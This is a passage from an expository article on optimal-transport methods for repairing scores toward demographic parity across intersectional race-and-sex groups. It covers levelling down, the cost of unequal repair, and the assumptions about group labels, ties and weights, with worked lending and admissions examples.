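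A single-attribute gap can also disappear while the intersectional groups remain unequal. If θ is 1 for Black men, 0.2 for white women and 0 for the others, the average scores are 60 for white women, 58 for white men, 50 for Black women and 52 for Black men. Women and men then both average 55, but white women average 2 points more than white men, and Black women average 2 points less than Black men. These opposite gaps cancel out in the averages for each sex, as in fairness gerrymandering, and here the repair itself caused the cancellation. Anyone who sets group-specific degrees therefore needs to check the intersectional groups as well as the overall averages by race and sex.

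### What happens to acceptance rates

People ultimately receive a loan or a college place, not a score. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a college admits the top half of all applicants. The acceptance rates are then approximately as follows.

| Degrees of repair | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 83% | 70% | 40% | 7% |
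| 0.5 for everyone | 69% | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| 0.9 for Black men, 0 for the rest | 75% | 61% | 30% | 33% |

Repairing only Black men's scores lowers nobody's score, but every other group loses places. Black women's admission rate falls from 40% to 30%, making them the group least likely to be admitted, whereas uniform repair would raise their rate to 46%. Giving extra repair to the most disadvantaged group can therefore harm the next most disadvantaged group, even though its scores don't change.

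Whether the other groups lose from unequal repair depends on whether the number of loans is fixed. A lender with enough money can fix the cutoff instead. If it accepts everyone who scores above 52.6, the score that half the applicants exceed before repair, the same repair raises Black men's acceptance rate from 7% to 42% and leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. The lender then lends to about 59% of applicants instead of 50%.

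### When repair lowers a disadvantaged group

A main limitation of the method, according to Zehlike and colleagues, is that a high θ removes part of a generally disadvantaged group's advantage in settings where that group scores above the barycenter. Suppose a lender sets θ = 0.9 for all women in the four-group example because women often face discrimination in lending. Black women's average rises from 50 to 51.8, but white women's falls from 62 to 53, which puts them 5 points behind white men. The average for all women drops from 56 to 52.4.

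They advise checking, at least superficially, how each group performs in the raw scores before setting its θ. A related suggestion is to split a group that contains both high and low scorers and give the high scorers less repair. This works best if some characteristic other than the score separates the two subgroups. If the decision maker divides the group at its median score, full repair spreads the lower half over the whole barycenter distribution. The highest scorers in the lower half can then overtake people in the upper half who had higher raw scores, so the method no longer guarantees that order within the original group is preserved.

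When groups' scores differ in spread, repair can raise a disadvantaged group's average while lowering the scores of its strongest candidates, so checking the average is not enough. Suppose Black women still average 50 but have a standard deviation of 15, while the barycenter has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 10. Full repair raises the group's average by 2 points but lowers the scores of everyone more than 0.4 standard deviations above the group's mean, which is about a third of Black women.

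A simple variation would prevent any score from falling by giving each person the larger of their raw score and their partly repaired score. Both scores rise with rank within the group, so taking the larger one keeps the order within each group. However, this makes parity impossible in the example, because the white groups keep their averages of 62 and 58 while the Black groups can rise no higher than 52. Zehlike and some other colleagues had earlier proposed a ranking method called FA*IR, which protects strong results in a different way. It guarantees a protected group a minimum share of the top places and changes nothing if the group already has more. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this as an advantage of FA*IR.

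### The objection to levelling down

In philosophy, levelling down means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but eight could survive if they got five units each.

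In 2023 Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that fairness methods in machine learning often level down. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, a paper that Mittelstadt and Russell co-wrote, illustrate the point with cancer detection. A method that forces a model to detect cancer equally well in every group may do so partly by missing more cancers in the groups that it served best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend "levelling up" instead, which means setting a maximum acceptable level of harm h and requiring

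harm in group g ≤ h, for every group g.

The constraint limits a harm in each group, such as the share of cancers missed or applicants rejected. Once every group meets the limit, the constraint gives no reason to make the better-off groups worse off.

The choice of test determines which of the two policies in the table of acceptance rates does better. If the college requires an acceptance rate of at least 30% in every group, repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 just passes, while uniform repair at 0.5 fails because only 24% of Black men get in. If the college instead compares the average scores of white and Black applicants, uniform repair does better, with a gap of 8 against 9.7.

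Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement about who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The system improved the settlement's fairness measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not require Meta to keep total views from falling, and the evaluation recommends that future regulation address this risk explicitly.

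### Levelling down across many groups

Intersectional groups make levelling down harder to notice, as Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fair Without Leveling Down*. They criticise differential fairness, a common measure of intersectional fairness, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the best-off group's performance and the worst-off group's. Suppose one model correctly identifies 50% of the qualified people in its worst-off group and 60% in its best-off group, while another identifies 65% and 95%. The second model serves both groups better, but the first counts as fairer because its value is lower (0.18 against 0.38). Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. When several attributes divide a population into many groups, most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so harm to those two barely affects the total.

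The same thing can happen with group-specific repair. Suppose the lender with a fixed cutoff of 52.6 fully repairs white women's scores and nobody else's. Their acceptance rate falls from 83% to 48%, and no other group's rate changes. The ratio of the highest acceptance rate to the lowest falls from 11.5 to 9.8, so differential fairness improves although nobody has gained.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared four fairness methods with an ordinary model. In one test, the model had to predict whether people in photographs were smiling, and the faces were divided into groups by four labels: sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. One method, FairGrad, raised the share of unsmiling faces wrongly labelled as smiling from 8% to 14% in the best-off group and from 36% to 39% in the worst-off group. Its differential fairness value still improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, though a change that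 small is within the variation between runs.

They counted three of the four methods as levelling down in this test, but they used a broad definition that includes any method that makes either the best-off or the worst-off group worse off than under the ordinary model. One of the three, INLP, does not level down in the philosophers' sense, because it lowered the error rate in the worst-off group from 36% to 34% while raising it in the best-off group from 8% to 9%.

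In a separate test on the same photographs, fairness methods helped the worst-off group less as the number of attributes grew. The best method improved that group's result by 0.26 with one attribute but only 0.03 with four, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-off group's results also got worse under every method, including the ordinary model. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this decline to the smaller number of training examples in each group.

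Their own measure, α-intersectional fairness, combines the worst-off group's error rate with a comparison between groups. If b and w are the error rates of the best-off and worst-off groups, the measure is

α·w + (1 − α)·b/w,

and lower values mean more fairness. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and they suggest 0.5 as a default. The measure rises when the best-off group does worse, so it does detect the harm that FairGrad caused, with an increase from 0.31 to 0.40.

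The ratio b/w falls when the worst-off group does worse, which wrongly counts as an improvement. If the error rates are 20% and 30% and α is 0.5, the measure is 0.48. If only the worst-off group's error rate changes, rising to 40%, the measure improves to 0.45. Maheshwari and colleagues also state that with α = 0 their measure ranks models in the same order as differential fairness, but for the two models above, the formula gives the opposite order. Their criticism of differential fairness is still valid, but reporting each group's results directly is safer than relying on their replacement measure.

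### Replies to the objection

When the number of places is fixed, lowering one group's acceptance rate frees places for other people, so levelling down would mean deliberately leaving places empty. Goethals and colleagues accept the levelling-down objection in general but argue that such redistribution is often necessary when resources are limited.

They also prove that levelling up as far as possible with limited resources makes the harm equal in every group. If accepting more members of a group reduces the harm to it, giving unfilled places to the worst-off groups lowers the greatest harm, and so does moving some places to them from a better-off group. The greatest harm is therefore at its lowest only when all places are full and all groups suffer equally. If accepting more people increases the harm, the least harmful choice is to accept nobody, and the groups are then trivially equal.

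If the harm is rejection, equal harm means equal acceptance rates. In the four-group example, the college admits half the applicants, so the highest minimum acceptance rate it can guarantee every group is 50%, which is also the rate full repair produces. Levelling up and demographic parity therefore give the same result when places are scarce and the minimum is as high as possible. They differ if the college chooses a lower minimum or can admit more people.

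*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a way to pursue equality without letting any group fall below its own baseline, which makes levelling down impossible. If each group's baseline is its current acceptance rate and every place is already full, no group can gain without pushing another below its baseline.

A higher acceptance rate is also not always a benefit. Goethals and colleagues note that a borrower who cannot repay may go bankrupt, and that unnecessary medical tests can cause alarm or even death. A repair that lowers a group's acceptance rate might spare some of its members loans they could not repay, but acceptance rates alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

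Hertweck and colleagues question whether minimum thresholds are enough. If every group must reach at least 90% on some measure and all of them do, levelling up permits one group to reach 100%. Someone who sees the remaining difference as a sign of structural injustice would still want to test for equality. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that reasonable people can disagree about this, and that the answer depends on how one understands structural injustice.

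Some philosophers reject the levelling-down objection. It seems to rest on the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone, which Temkin (2003) challenges in *Egalitarianism Defended*. According to Hertweck and colleagues, Temkin holds that equality is part of what justice means even if it requires levelling down, but that other values may outweigh it. On this view, the lender who cut white women's acceptance rate from 83% to 48% made the outcome better in one respect, by making it more equal, but could still have been wrong to do it.

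## When is unequal repair worth its cost?

If the aim is to reduce overall differences between groups, unequal repair increases prediction error more than necessary. This follows from a theorem in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020). Unequal repair can still be the best choice for a decision maker who has a different aim or evidence that raw scores are more biased for some groups than for others.

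### The cheapest way to reduce unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness U of a set of scores as the weighted sum of the groups' squared distances to their barycenter:

U = w₁W₁² + w₂W₂² + … + w_G W_G².

Here W_k is group k's distance from the barycenter in score points, and the weights are usually the groups' population shares. U is zero only under demographic parity. For the raw scores, U equals the cost of full repair, which moves every group all the way to the barycenter.

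A decision maker who finds full repair too expensive can let a fraction α of the original unfairness remain. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the cheapest way to meet this limit is uniform repair with

θ = 1 − √α,

at a cost of (1 − √α)² × U. The square root appears because uniform repair leaves 1 − θ of every distance, and therefore (1 − θ)² of the unfairness. The proof assumes that ties are negligible, but it covers every way of assigning new scores, including those that don't move groups toward the barycenter. Zehlike and colleagues' optimality theorem covers only full repair, so this result extends it to partial repair.

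Using one θ for all groups is best for a geometric reason. The four equal groups from the previous section have means of 62, 58, 50 and 38, which can be treated as the coordinates of a single point. Parity holds along the line where all four coordinates are equal, and the nearest point on that line is the barycenter, (52, 52, 52, 52). The cost of repair is the squared distance from the raw point to the repaired point, and the remaining unfairness is the squared distance from the repaired point to the line. The shortest way to bring the point within a given distance of the line is to move it straight toward the barycenter. At every stage of that move, all four coordinates have covered the same fraction of their distance to 52, which corresponds to using the same θ for every group.

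The cost rises slowly at first and then steeply.

| Unfairness that remains (α) | θ | Share of the cost of full repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 8.6% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 81% |
| 0% | 1 | 100% |

Removing the first half of the unfairness takes less than a tenth of the cost of full repair, while removing the last hundredth takes almost a fifth. This is a strong argument for partial repair, but not for repairing groups to different degrees.

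### Two related results

Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They pick two groups at random, take the squared Wasserstein distance between them, average this over all possible picks, and call the square root of the average D. For any new scores,

√(cost of repair) + D/√2 ≥ √(cost of full repair).

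The two sides are equal only if every group has moved the same fraction of the way to the barycenter. When each person has a single score, D² is twice U, so the two theorems describe the same trade-off. Xu and Strohmer's version also covers scores with several components.

The second result concerns counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if they had belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in its causal model, this amounts to demographic parity among people of equal underlying ability. For example, male and female students of the same ability should have the same distribution of predicted grades. If a fraction α of the unfairness may remain, the unique best solution again uses θ = 1 − √α for every group and at every level of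 ability, even if the groups differ greatly at one level and hardly at all at another. The cost formula is the same as in the first result. The method depends on inferring ability correctly from the available data.

Generali Lince and colleagues also measured how repair affects accuracy when predicting the first-year grades of Black and white students in the law school records that Zehlike and colleagues had used. Their repair raised the typical prediction error by 5.4%, compared with 5.2% for ordinary repair to demographic parity. When they estimated ability another way, the increases were 0.2% and 2.4%, respectively.

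### The price of repairing only one group

In the four-group example, the distances from the barycenter are 10, 6, 2 and 14 points, so the original unfairness is (100 + 36 + 4 + 196)/4 = 84. Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 moves a quarter of the population by 12.6 points, at a cost of 39.7, and leaves unfairness of 25.6. Uniform repair with θ of about 0.45 leaves the same unfairness at less than half the cost, 16.9. At a cost of 39.7, uniform repair could reduce unfairness to 8.2.

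Much of the waste comes from leaving the other groups untouched. White women stay 10 points above the barycenter, and moving them even slightly would reduce unfairness at little cost. If θ is 0.9 for Black men and 0.5 for everyone else, the cost is 48.4 and the remaining unfairness is 7.3. Uniform repair would reach the same level of unfairness at a cost of 41.8, so the unequal degrees of repair now add only about 16% to the cost.

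Unequal repair can also cost money. If the scores are salaries, as in an example from Chzhen and Schreuder, and the groups are equal in size, uniform repair leaves the employer's total budget unchanged. Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 would increase the budget by 6%.

Another possible drawback of repair is that people with similar raw scores end up far apart. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, consider a strict rule that the difference between two people's repaired scores must stay below a fixed multiple of the difference between their raw scores, whichever groups they belong to. They prove that, under mild assumptions, even slight uniform repair breaks this rule unless the raw scores already satisfy parity. A weaker rule requires only that people whose raw scores differ by less than ε end up less than δ apart.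 If ε is smaller than δ, some degree of uniform repair always satisfies this weaker rule.

In the four-group example, uniform repair separates a white woman and a Black man with the same raw score by 24θ points, so θ can be as high as 0.5 if ε is 2 and δ is 14. Unequal repair does worse on this measure too. Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 separates the same two people by 12.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the uniform repair that leaves the same amount of unfairness.

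### A limit on each group's distance

The theorems assume that the decision maker cares about a total across groups. That total can be low even when one group remains far behind, so a decision maker might prefer to limit each group's distance separately. The rule below and the priority rule after it are original derivations, not published results. Both keep the barycenter of the raw scores as a fixed target.

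Suppose that no group may remain more than c points from the barycenter. Repair leaves group k at a distance of (1 − θ_k)W_k, and a higher θ_k costs more, so the cheapest choice is the smallest θ_k that meets the limit:

θ_k = max(0, 1 − c/W_k).

With c = 6, θ is 0.4 for white women and 0.57 for Black men. It is 0 for white men and Black women because they are already close enough. Uniform repair would have to use 0.57 for everyone to bring Black men within the limit.

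| Policy | White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Cost | Remaining unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 for Black men only | 62 | 58 | 50 | 50.6 | 39.7 | 25.6 |
| θ = 0.45 for everyone | 57.5 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 44.3 | 16.9 | 25.6 |
| Limit of 6 points per group | 58 | 58 | 50 | 46 | 20 | 27 |
| θ = 0.57 for everyone | 56.3 | 54.6 | 51.1 | 46 | 27.4 | 15.4 |

Unequal repair meets the limit at a cost of 20, compared with 27.4 for the uniform repair that also meets it. Uniform repair moves white women further than the limit requires, and it also moves white men and Black women, who already meet the limit. But unequal repair leaves total unfairness at 27, compared with 15.4 under uniform repair. The decision maker has to choose whether to prioritize the worst-placed group or total unfairness.

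This rule treats all groups alike, since c is the same for every group, and the degrees of repair differ only because the distances do. If the groups' distributions differ only in their means, the rule can't make one group overtake another, although two groups can end up with the same mean, as white women and white men do at 58.

Keeping the target fixed matters. The limit raises the overall average from 52 to 53, which leaves Black men 7 points below the new average. If the limit of 6 applied to the distance from the average after repair, the lowest-cost means would be 58, 56, 48 and 46, at a cost of 22. Black women's scores would then fall by 2 points, away from the barycenter, and no θ between 0 and 1 can move scores in that direction.

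### A limit on every pair of groups

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) contains the closest published method to this rule. It limits the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to a chosen tolerance, set as an absolute number of points. Chzhen and Schreuder's limit is instead a fraction of the original unfairness, so it allows larger gaps when the raw scores are more unequal.

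Suppose that the means of the four groups may differ by at most 12 points. The lowest-cost solution has means of 56.7 for white women, 56.7 for white men, 50 for Black women and 44.7 for Black men. Its degrees of repair are about 0.53, 0.22, 0 and 0.48 in the same order, so the highest degree applies to the highest-scoring group rather than the most disadvantaged one. This solution costs 18.7, while uniform repair would need θ = 0.5 and cost 21.

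With only two groups, Wang and colleagues derive exact formulas for three versions of the limit:

- A limit on the root-mean-square gap shrinks the gap by the same factor at every rank, which is uniform repair.
- A limit on the largest gap at any rank reduces only the gaps that exceed it.
- A limit on the average absolute gap closes every gap smaller than some threshold and reduces larger gaps by that threshold.

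In the last two versions, the degree of repair can vary by rank instead of by group. If the gap is 4 points among low scorers and 12 among high scorers, a limit of 6 on the largest gap leaves low scores unchanged and halves the gap among high scorers, which a single θ for each group can't do.

### Giving some groups priority

A decision maker may also consider it more urgent to help some groups than others. Let λ_k be the priority of group k, meaning the weight on its remaining squared distance compared with the cost of moving its scores. For each group, the decision maker then minimises

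θ_k² W_k² + λ_k (1 − θ_k)² W_k².

The best degree of repair is

θ_k = λ_k / (1 + λ_k).

The group's distance cancels out, so under this rule θ differs between groups only if their priorities do. The formula can also be used to find the priority implied by any choice of θ. A θ of 0.5 implies a priority of 1, 0.9 implies 9, and 0.99 implies 99, so the small increase from 0.9 to 0.99 requires an elevenfold increase in priority. No finite priority justifies full repair (θ = 1).

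Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 therefore gives their remaining distance nine times as much weight as the cost of moving them. It gives Black women's remaining distance no weight, which is hard to justify if they are disadvantaged too. Setting θ to 0.5 for Black women would give them a priority of 1, one-ninth of Black men's. If Black women's scores are left unrepaired, Black men overtake them once Black men's priority exceeds 6.

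One reason for unequal priorities is that groups differ in size. Suppose one group contains 40% of the population and another 10%, and the decision maker wants both groups' remaining distances to count equally. Each member of the smaller group then needs four times the weight. If the larger group has a priority of 1 and a θ of 0.5, the smaller group has a priority of 4 and a θ of 0.8. The decision maker can therefore give small intersectional groups more repair without claiming that their scores are more biased.

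Chzhen and Schreuder's theorem does not rule this out, because it uses the same weights for cost and for unfairness. The decision maker can choose those weights, but the choice moves the barycenter and leaves θ the same for every group. With two groups, weights equal to population shares move the minority most of the way toward the majority, and weights inversely proportional to population shares move the majority most of the way toward the minority. Equal weights place the barycenter midway between the two groups.

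The formula makes explicit the priorities implied by a choice of θ, but it cannot determine which priorities are right or who may set them.

### When the raw scores are more biased for some groups

The arguments above treat any change in the raw scores as a loss, which is correct if the raw score is the best possible prediction of the outcome that matters. In that case, as Xu and Strohmer show in their work on the trade-off, the squared prediction error after repair is the unavoidable error plus the cost of repair. But if the raw scores are biased, changing them can make them more accurate.

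Suppose, as in the previous section, that biased measurement has lowered Black men's scores by 12.6 points and affected nobody else. This bias gives the raw scores an average squared error of 39.7. Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 removes all of that error, and in this case the theorem's cost of unequal repair is exactly the error removed. The uniform repair, which seemed to have a much lower cost, leaves an error of 17.0 because it raises Black men's scores too little and changes the other three groups' scores, which were already correct.

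This is Zehlike and colleagues' main argument for a higher θ where scores are more biased. They add that if the scores are too far from reality to give meaningful guidance, the decision maker should discard the model instead of repairing it.

More bias does not always call for a higher θ, however. Uniform repair already moves distant groups by more points. The right degree of repair is the share of a group's distance from the barycenter that comes from bias:

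θ_k = (points of bias pushing group k away from the barycenter) / (distance of group k from the barycenter).

If bias has lowered Black men's scores by 7 points and Black women's by 1 point, the right θ is 0.5 for both, although the bias against Black men is seven times as large. If the bias against Black women is instead 1.5 points, they need a higher θ than Black men, 0.75. Evidence that one group faces more bias than another is therefore not enough to justify unequal repair.

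### What evidence the bias argument needs

To set θ this way, a decision maker has to estimate the bias in points for every intersectional group. That requires a more reliable measurement of what the score is meant to measure, at least for a sample of each group. A college might have independent examiners re-mark some tests without knowing who took them, or compare admission scores with later grades.

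Such comparisons can mislead, because later grades may be biased too and a bank sees repayments only from the people it accepted. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that bias in recorded outcomes is hard to identify without access to the correct ones. It also distinguishes this bias, which is systematic, from random noise. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the effect of noise but not the bias.

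Estimates of θ are also least precise for groups near the barycenter. Suppose a lender obtains a reliable second measurement for 100 people in each group, and the differences between the two measurements have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the estimated bias is then 1 point. For Black men, who are 14 points from the barycenter, the uncertainty in θ is about 0.07. For Black women, who are 2 points away, it is 0.5, or half the range. Estimating θ as precisely for Black women as for Black men would take a sample of 4,900 Black women.

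Repair moves each rank by a fixed share of its distance to the barycenter, so the bias must also follow that pattern for repair to correct it fully. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* tested a related assumption in simulated lending data, where the true outcome did not depend on group membership but the recorded outcome was biased. Enforcing demographic parity removed all the disparities when the bias was a simple linear shift. The thesis attributes this success to the assumed linear shift, not to a general property of measurement bias.

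Ignoring differences in bias is risky too. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting biased training data, cites a 2021 analysis by a different Wang and colleagues, who found that if recorded outcomes contain more errors for some groups than others, imposing parity without accounting for this can make a classifier less accurate and less fair.

A decision maker with good estimates of bias may not need θ. Adding back the points that biased measurement removed corrects a group's scores directly, even in the cases from the previous section that no θ between 0 and 1 can correct. Evidence of unequal bias therefore supports correcting groups differently, but it supports a separate θ for each group only when bias accounts for the same share of the score's present distance from the barycenter at every rank.

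## What do optimal transport methods assume about groups?

To repair a score, a decision maker needs only the person's group, their rank within it and the barycenter. This relies on five assumptions: everyone belongs to one known group, tied scores are rare, group labels are unrelated to one another, only rank matters within a group, and the weights give each group its proper influence on the barycenter. Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions, but usually only for two groups.

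### Everyone belongs to one known group

A wrong group label changes a person's repaired score. In the earlier example of four equal groups, the mean scores are 62 for white women, 58 for white men, 50 for Black women and 38 for Black men, and the barycenter's mean is 52. Full repair raises a Black man's score by 14 points, but lowers it by 6 if the records list him as white. Someone with one Black and one white parent may fit either label, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

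Decision makers often lack data on people's protected attributes. Zhou and Mareček (2023) point out in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* that US lending rules generally forbid creditors to ask applicants about race or sex, and that France does not record race or ethnicity even in its census.

One response is to infer the group from other data. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) derives the most accurate prediction that satisfies demographic parity when the protected attribute is unavailable. This prediction relies on an estimate of each person's group, so it still treats people differently by group, though indirectly. It also does not always preserve order. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) covers known groups, unknown groups and groups guessed from a proxy in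 a single framework, again for two groups. Guessing is harder for intersectional groups because the errors compound. If guesses of race and sex are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right only 81% of the time.

Zhou and Mareček avoid guessing anyone's group. Their "group-blind" method applies the same rule to everyone and needs only each group's score distribution in the wider population, for example from a census. It assumes that the applicants are an unbiased sample of that population. For each raw score s, the method computes

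V(s) = (share of group A scoring s − share of group B scoring s) / (share of all applicants scoring s).

The rule then draws each person's new score at random, with probabilities that depend on their raw score. The groups have the same distribution of new scores if V averages zero among the people who receive each new score.

Their smallest example shows how much information this can remove. Groups A and B each have three people, and there are two possible scores. One member of A and two members of B have the first score, and the other three people have the second. Assigning everyone one of two new scores by coin flip gives both groups the same distribution. Any group-blind rule that achieves parity here must assign new scores with the same probabilities at both raw scores, so the repaired scores contain no information about the raw ones. Repaired scores can retain more information when there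 are more possible scores, but every additional group adds a constraint and reduces how much they retain.

Zhou and Mareček consider only two groups. They had no separate population data for their experiments, so they calculated the group distributions from the same data they repaired, which left the sampling assumption untested. An intersectional version would need the score distribution of every intersectional group. A census might provide this for income, but not for a lender's own credit scores.

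### Each group's scores form a continuous distribution

If scores are continuous, each raw score has exactly one destination, but ties break this rule. For example, if everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 60 and the other half 80, the barycenter with equal weights has half its members at 55 and half at 65. Full repair must then move half of group A to 55 and half to 65, but their identical scores give no basis for choosing which members go to which score.

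*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, by del Barrio and colleagues, compares two ways to handle this problem, which arises in any finite data set when groups differ in size. One gives each person the average of their possible destinations. Everyone in A then scores 60, while B's members score 55 or 65. The groups have the same average but different distributions, so a cutoff of 62 would accept half of B and nobody from A.

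The other way splits each person into weighted copies, so each member of A counts as half a person at 55 and half a person at 65. This achieves exact parity and suits training data, where records can have fractional weights. But a college cannot admit half an applicant, so it would have to draw lots. Adding random noise to tied scores, as Zehlike and colleagues suggest, is also a lottery, because the noise decides who ranks higher.

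Del Barrio and colleagues also use chance deliberately, instead of moving every score part of the way. They object that partly repaired scores can still reveal a person's group. Suppose that two groups each have scores spread evenly over a range 1 point wide, and that the ranges start 10 points apart. At 90% repair (θ = 0.9), the ranges still start 1 point apart, so they do not overlap, and a cutoff between them accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

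Their alternative, Random Repair, gives each person the barycenter score with probability λ and otherwise leaves the raw score unchanged. The two groups' acceptance rates can then differ by at most 1 − λ at any cutoff, or 10 percentage points if λ is 0.9. However, the mean squared change in scores is λ times that of full repair, instead of θ² times. If λ and θ are both 0.9, that is 90% instead of 81%. Random Repair can also give different scores to people in the same group who had identical scores, and it can reverse the order of others.

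Random Repair was proposed with one λ for all groups, but it could use a different λ for each. The lower λ of any two groups would then determine the guaranteed limit on the gap between their acceptance rates. With λ = 0.9 for Black men and 0.5 for everyone else, the acceptance rates of Black men and another group could still differ by up to 50 percentage points.

Another difficulty is that a calculation from finite data gives destinations only for the people in that data. A decision maker can place a new applicant between their nearest neighbours when each person has a single score, but this is harder with several features per person. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* develops a method for that case which preserves a multidimensional version of order. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) design the repair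 on a small data set with known groups and then apply it to a large archive.

Both methods handle two groups and assume that the new data follow the same distributions as the old. If a lender designed full repair for the four groups and Black men's average raw score later rose from 38 to 48, the old rule would still add 14 points. Black men would then average 62, 10 points more than everyone else.

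### Group labels have no connection with one another

Black women share one attribute with Black men and another with white women, but the barycenter depends only on each group's score distribution and weight. Swapping the labels of two equal-sized groups therefore changes neither the barycenter nor the transport cost of repair, even if it completely changes the pattern of disadvantage.

The table splits the original unfairness of 84 in the four-group example into three parts. The race part is the square of half the race gap, the sex part is the same for the sex gap, and the combination part is the remainder. The second row shows the example with the scores of white men and Black men swapped.

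| White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Race | Sex | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 58 | 50 | 38 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 62 | 38 | 50 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Most of the unfairness is associated with race in the first population and with particular combinations of race and sex in the second. Both populations have a total unfairness of 84 and the same barycenter, and uniform repair shrinks all three parts of the unfairness by the same proportion.

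Treating the groups as an unstructured list avoids assuming that Black women's disadvantage is the sum of a race effect and a sex effect, an assumption that Crenshaw argues is sometimes false. But a decision maker must then choose each θ separately, and evidence about bias against Black men does not inform the choice for Black women.

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) also uses a single discrete label for the protected attribute. Four intersectional groups can be labelled 1 to 4, but the labels don't record that two of them share a race. Methods that repair one attribute after another keep this information, though the order of the attributes can affect the result when each person has several scores.

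### Only rank within the group matters

Full repair gives the same score to people at the same rank in different groups, such as the median Black man and the median white woman. This lets the method compare people without an independent measure of how similar they are. Zehlike and colleagues argue that such a measure is rarely available, and that anyone who had an objective one could base decisions on it directly, without the scores.

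The belief that "we're all equal" supports giving groups the same distribution, but it does not imply that biased measurement preserved the order within each group. Suppose biased tests lowered the scores of Black women from poorly funded schools by 10 points and did not affect other Black women. Repair preserves the order within the group, so the affected women still rank below other Black women who are no better qualified, whatever θ is chosen for Black women.

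Differences inside one group can also affect people in another. Suppose that group A's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60, while half of group B scores between 30 and 40 and the other half between 70 and 80. At the median, B's scores jump by 30 points, so the barycenter of the two equally weighted groups jumps by 15. If two members of A have raw scores just below and just above 50, full repair places them about 15 points apart, solely because of the gap between the two halves of B.

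Conditional repair accounts for some of these differences by comparing only people who are alike in another respect. For example, Langbridge and colleagues compute one barycenter for people with a college education and another for everyone else, so race no longer affects the data among people with the same level of education. They do not try to correct the fact that more white people have a college education, which they regard as a problem in society and not in the model.

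A gap between the groups can therefore remain. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 30% of other applicants have a college education, and repair gives college-educated applicants an average score of 70 and the rest an average of 50 in both groups. White applicants then average 62 and the others 56. Langbridge and colleagues call conditional fairness a necessary condition for overall parity, but neither condition implies the other. The groups could also have equal overall averages because opposite gaps at the two levels of education cancel out, as in fairness gerrymandering.

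The choice of the other variable therefore matters as much as the choice of θ. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls the characteristics that may justify differences "legitimate features" and requires parity only at values of those features that occur in both groups. If seniority counts as legitimate, for example, layoffs at General Motors that depend only on seniority satisfy conditional parity, even though Black women lacked seniority because the company had not hired them earlier.

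The other variable could be a protected attribute. In the four-group example, repairing by race separately among women and among men would give both groups of women an average of 56 and both groups of men an average of 48. This would remove the race gap but leave the 8-point sex gap.

Both of these conditional methods use a protected attribute with two values. Generali Lince and colleagues allow any number of groups. Their method compares people of equal ability by computing a separate barycenter of all the groups at each ability level. With four groups and five levels, it requires 20 score distributions, each estimated from fewer people than a whole group contains.

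### The weights give each group its proper influence

The barycenter is a weighted average, so someone has to choose each group's weight. Suppose the four groups keep their average scores but now differ in size. The table shows how full repair changes each group's average under two choices of weights.

| Weights | Barycenter's mean | White women (45%) | White men (45%) | Black women (9%) | Black men (1%) | Cost |
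|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 58.9 | −3.1 | +0.9 | +8.9 | +20.9 | 16.2 |
| Equal | 52 | −10 | −6 | +2 | +14 | 63.5 |

Weighting groups by population share greatly reduces how much repair changes scores overall, because the barycenter lies close to most people's existing scores. It also gives the smallest group almost no influence on the barycenter. Omitting Black men would move it by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.7 points under equal weights. The choice of weights also determines whether repair raises or lowers white men's scores.

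The weights, like the choice of target in the first college example, do not affect who gets in if a college uses full repair and has a fixed number of places. They do matter to a lender with a fixed cutoff. They also matter to anyone who uses unequal degrees of repair, because the effect of a given θ depends on them. Repairing only Black men's scores at θ = 0.9 brings their average to 50.6 under equal weights but to 56.8 under population shares, while Black women's average stays at 50. Black men's average passes Black women's once θ exceeds 0.86 under equal weights, or 0.57 under population shares.

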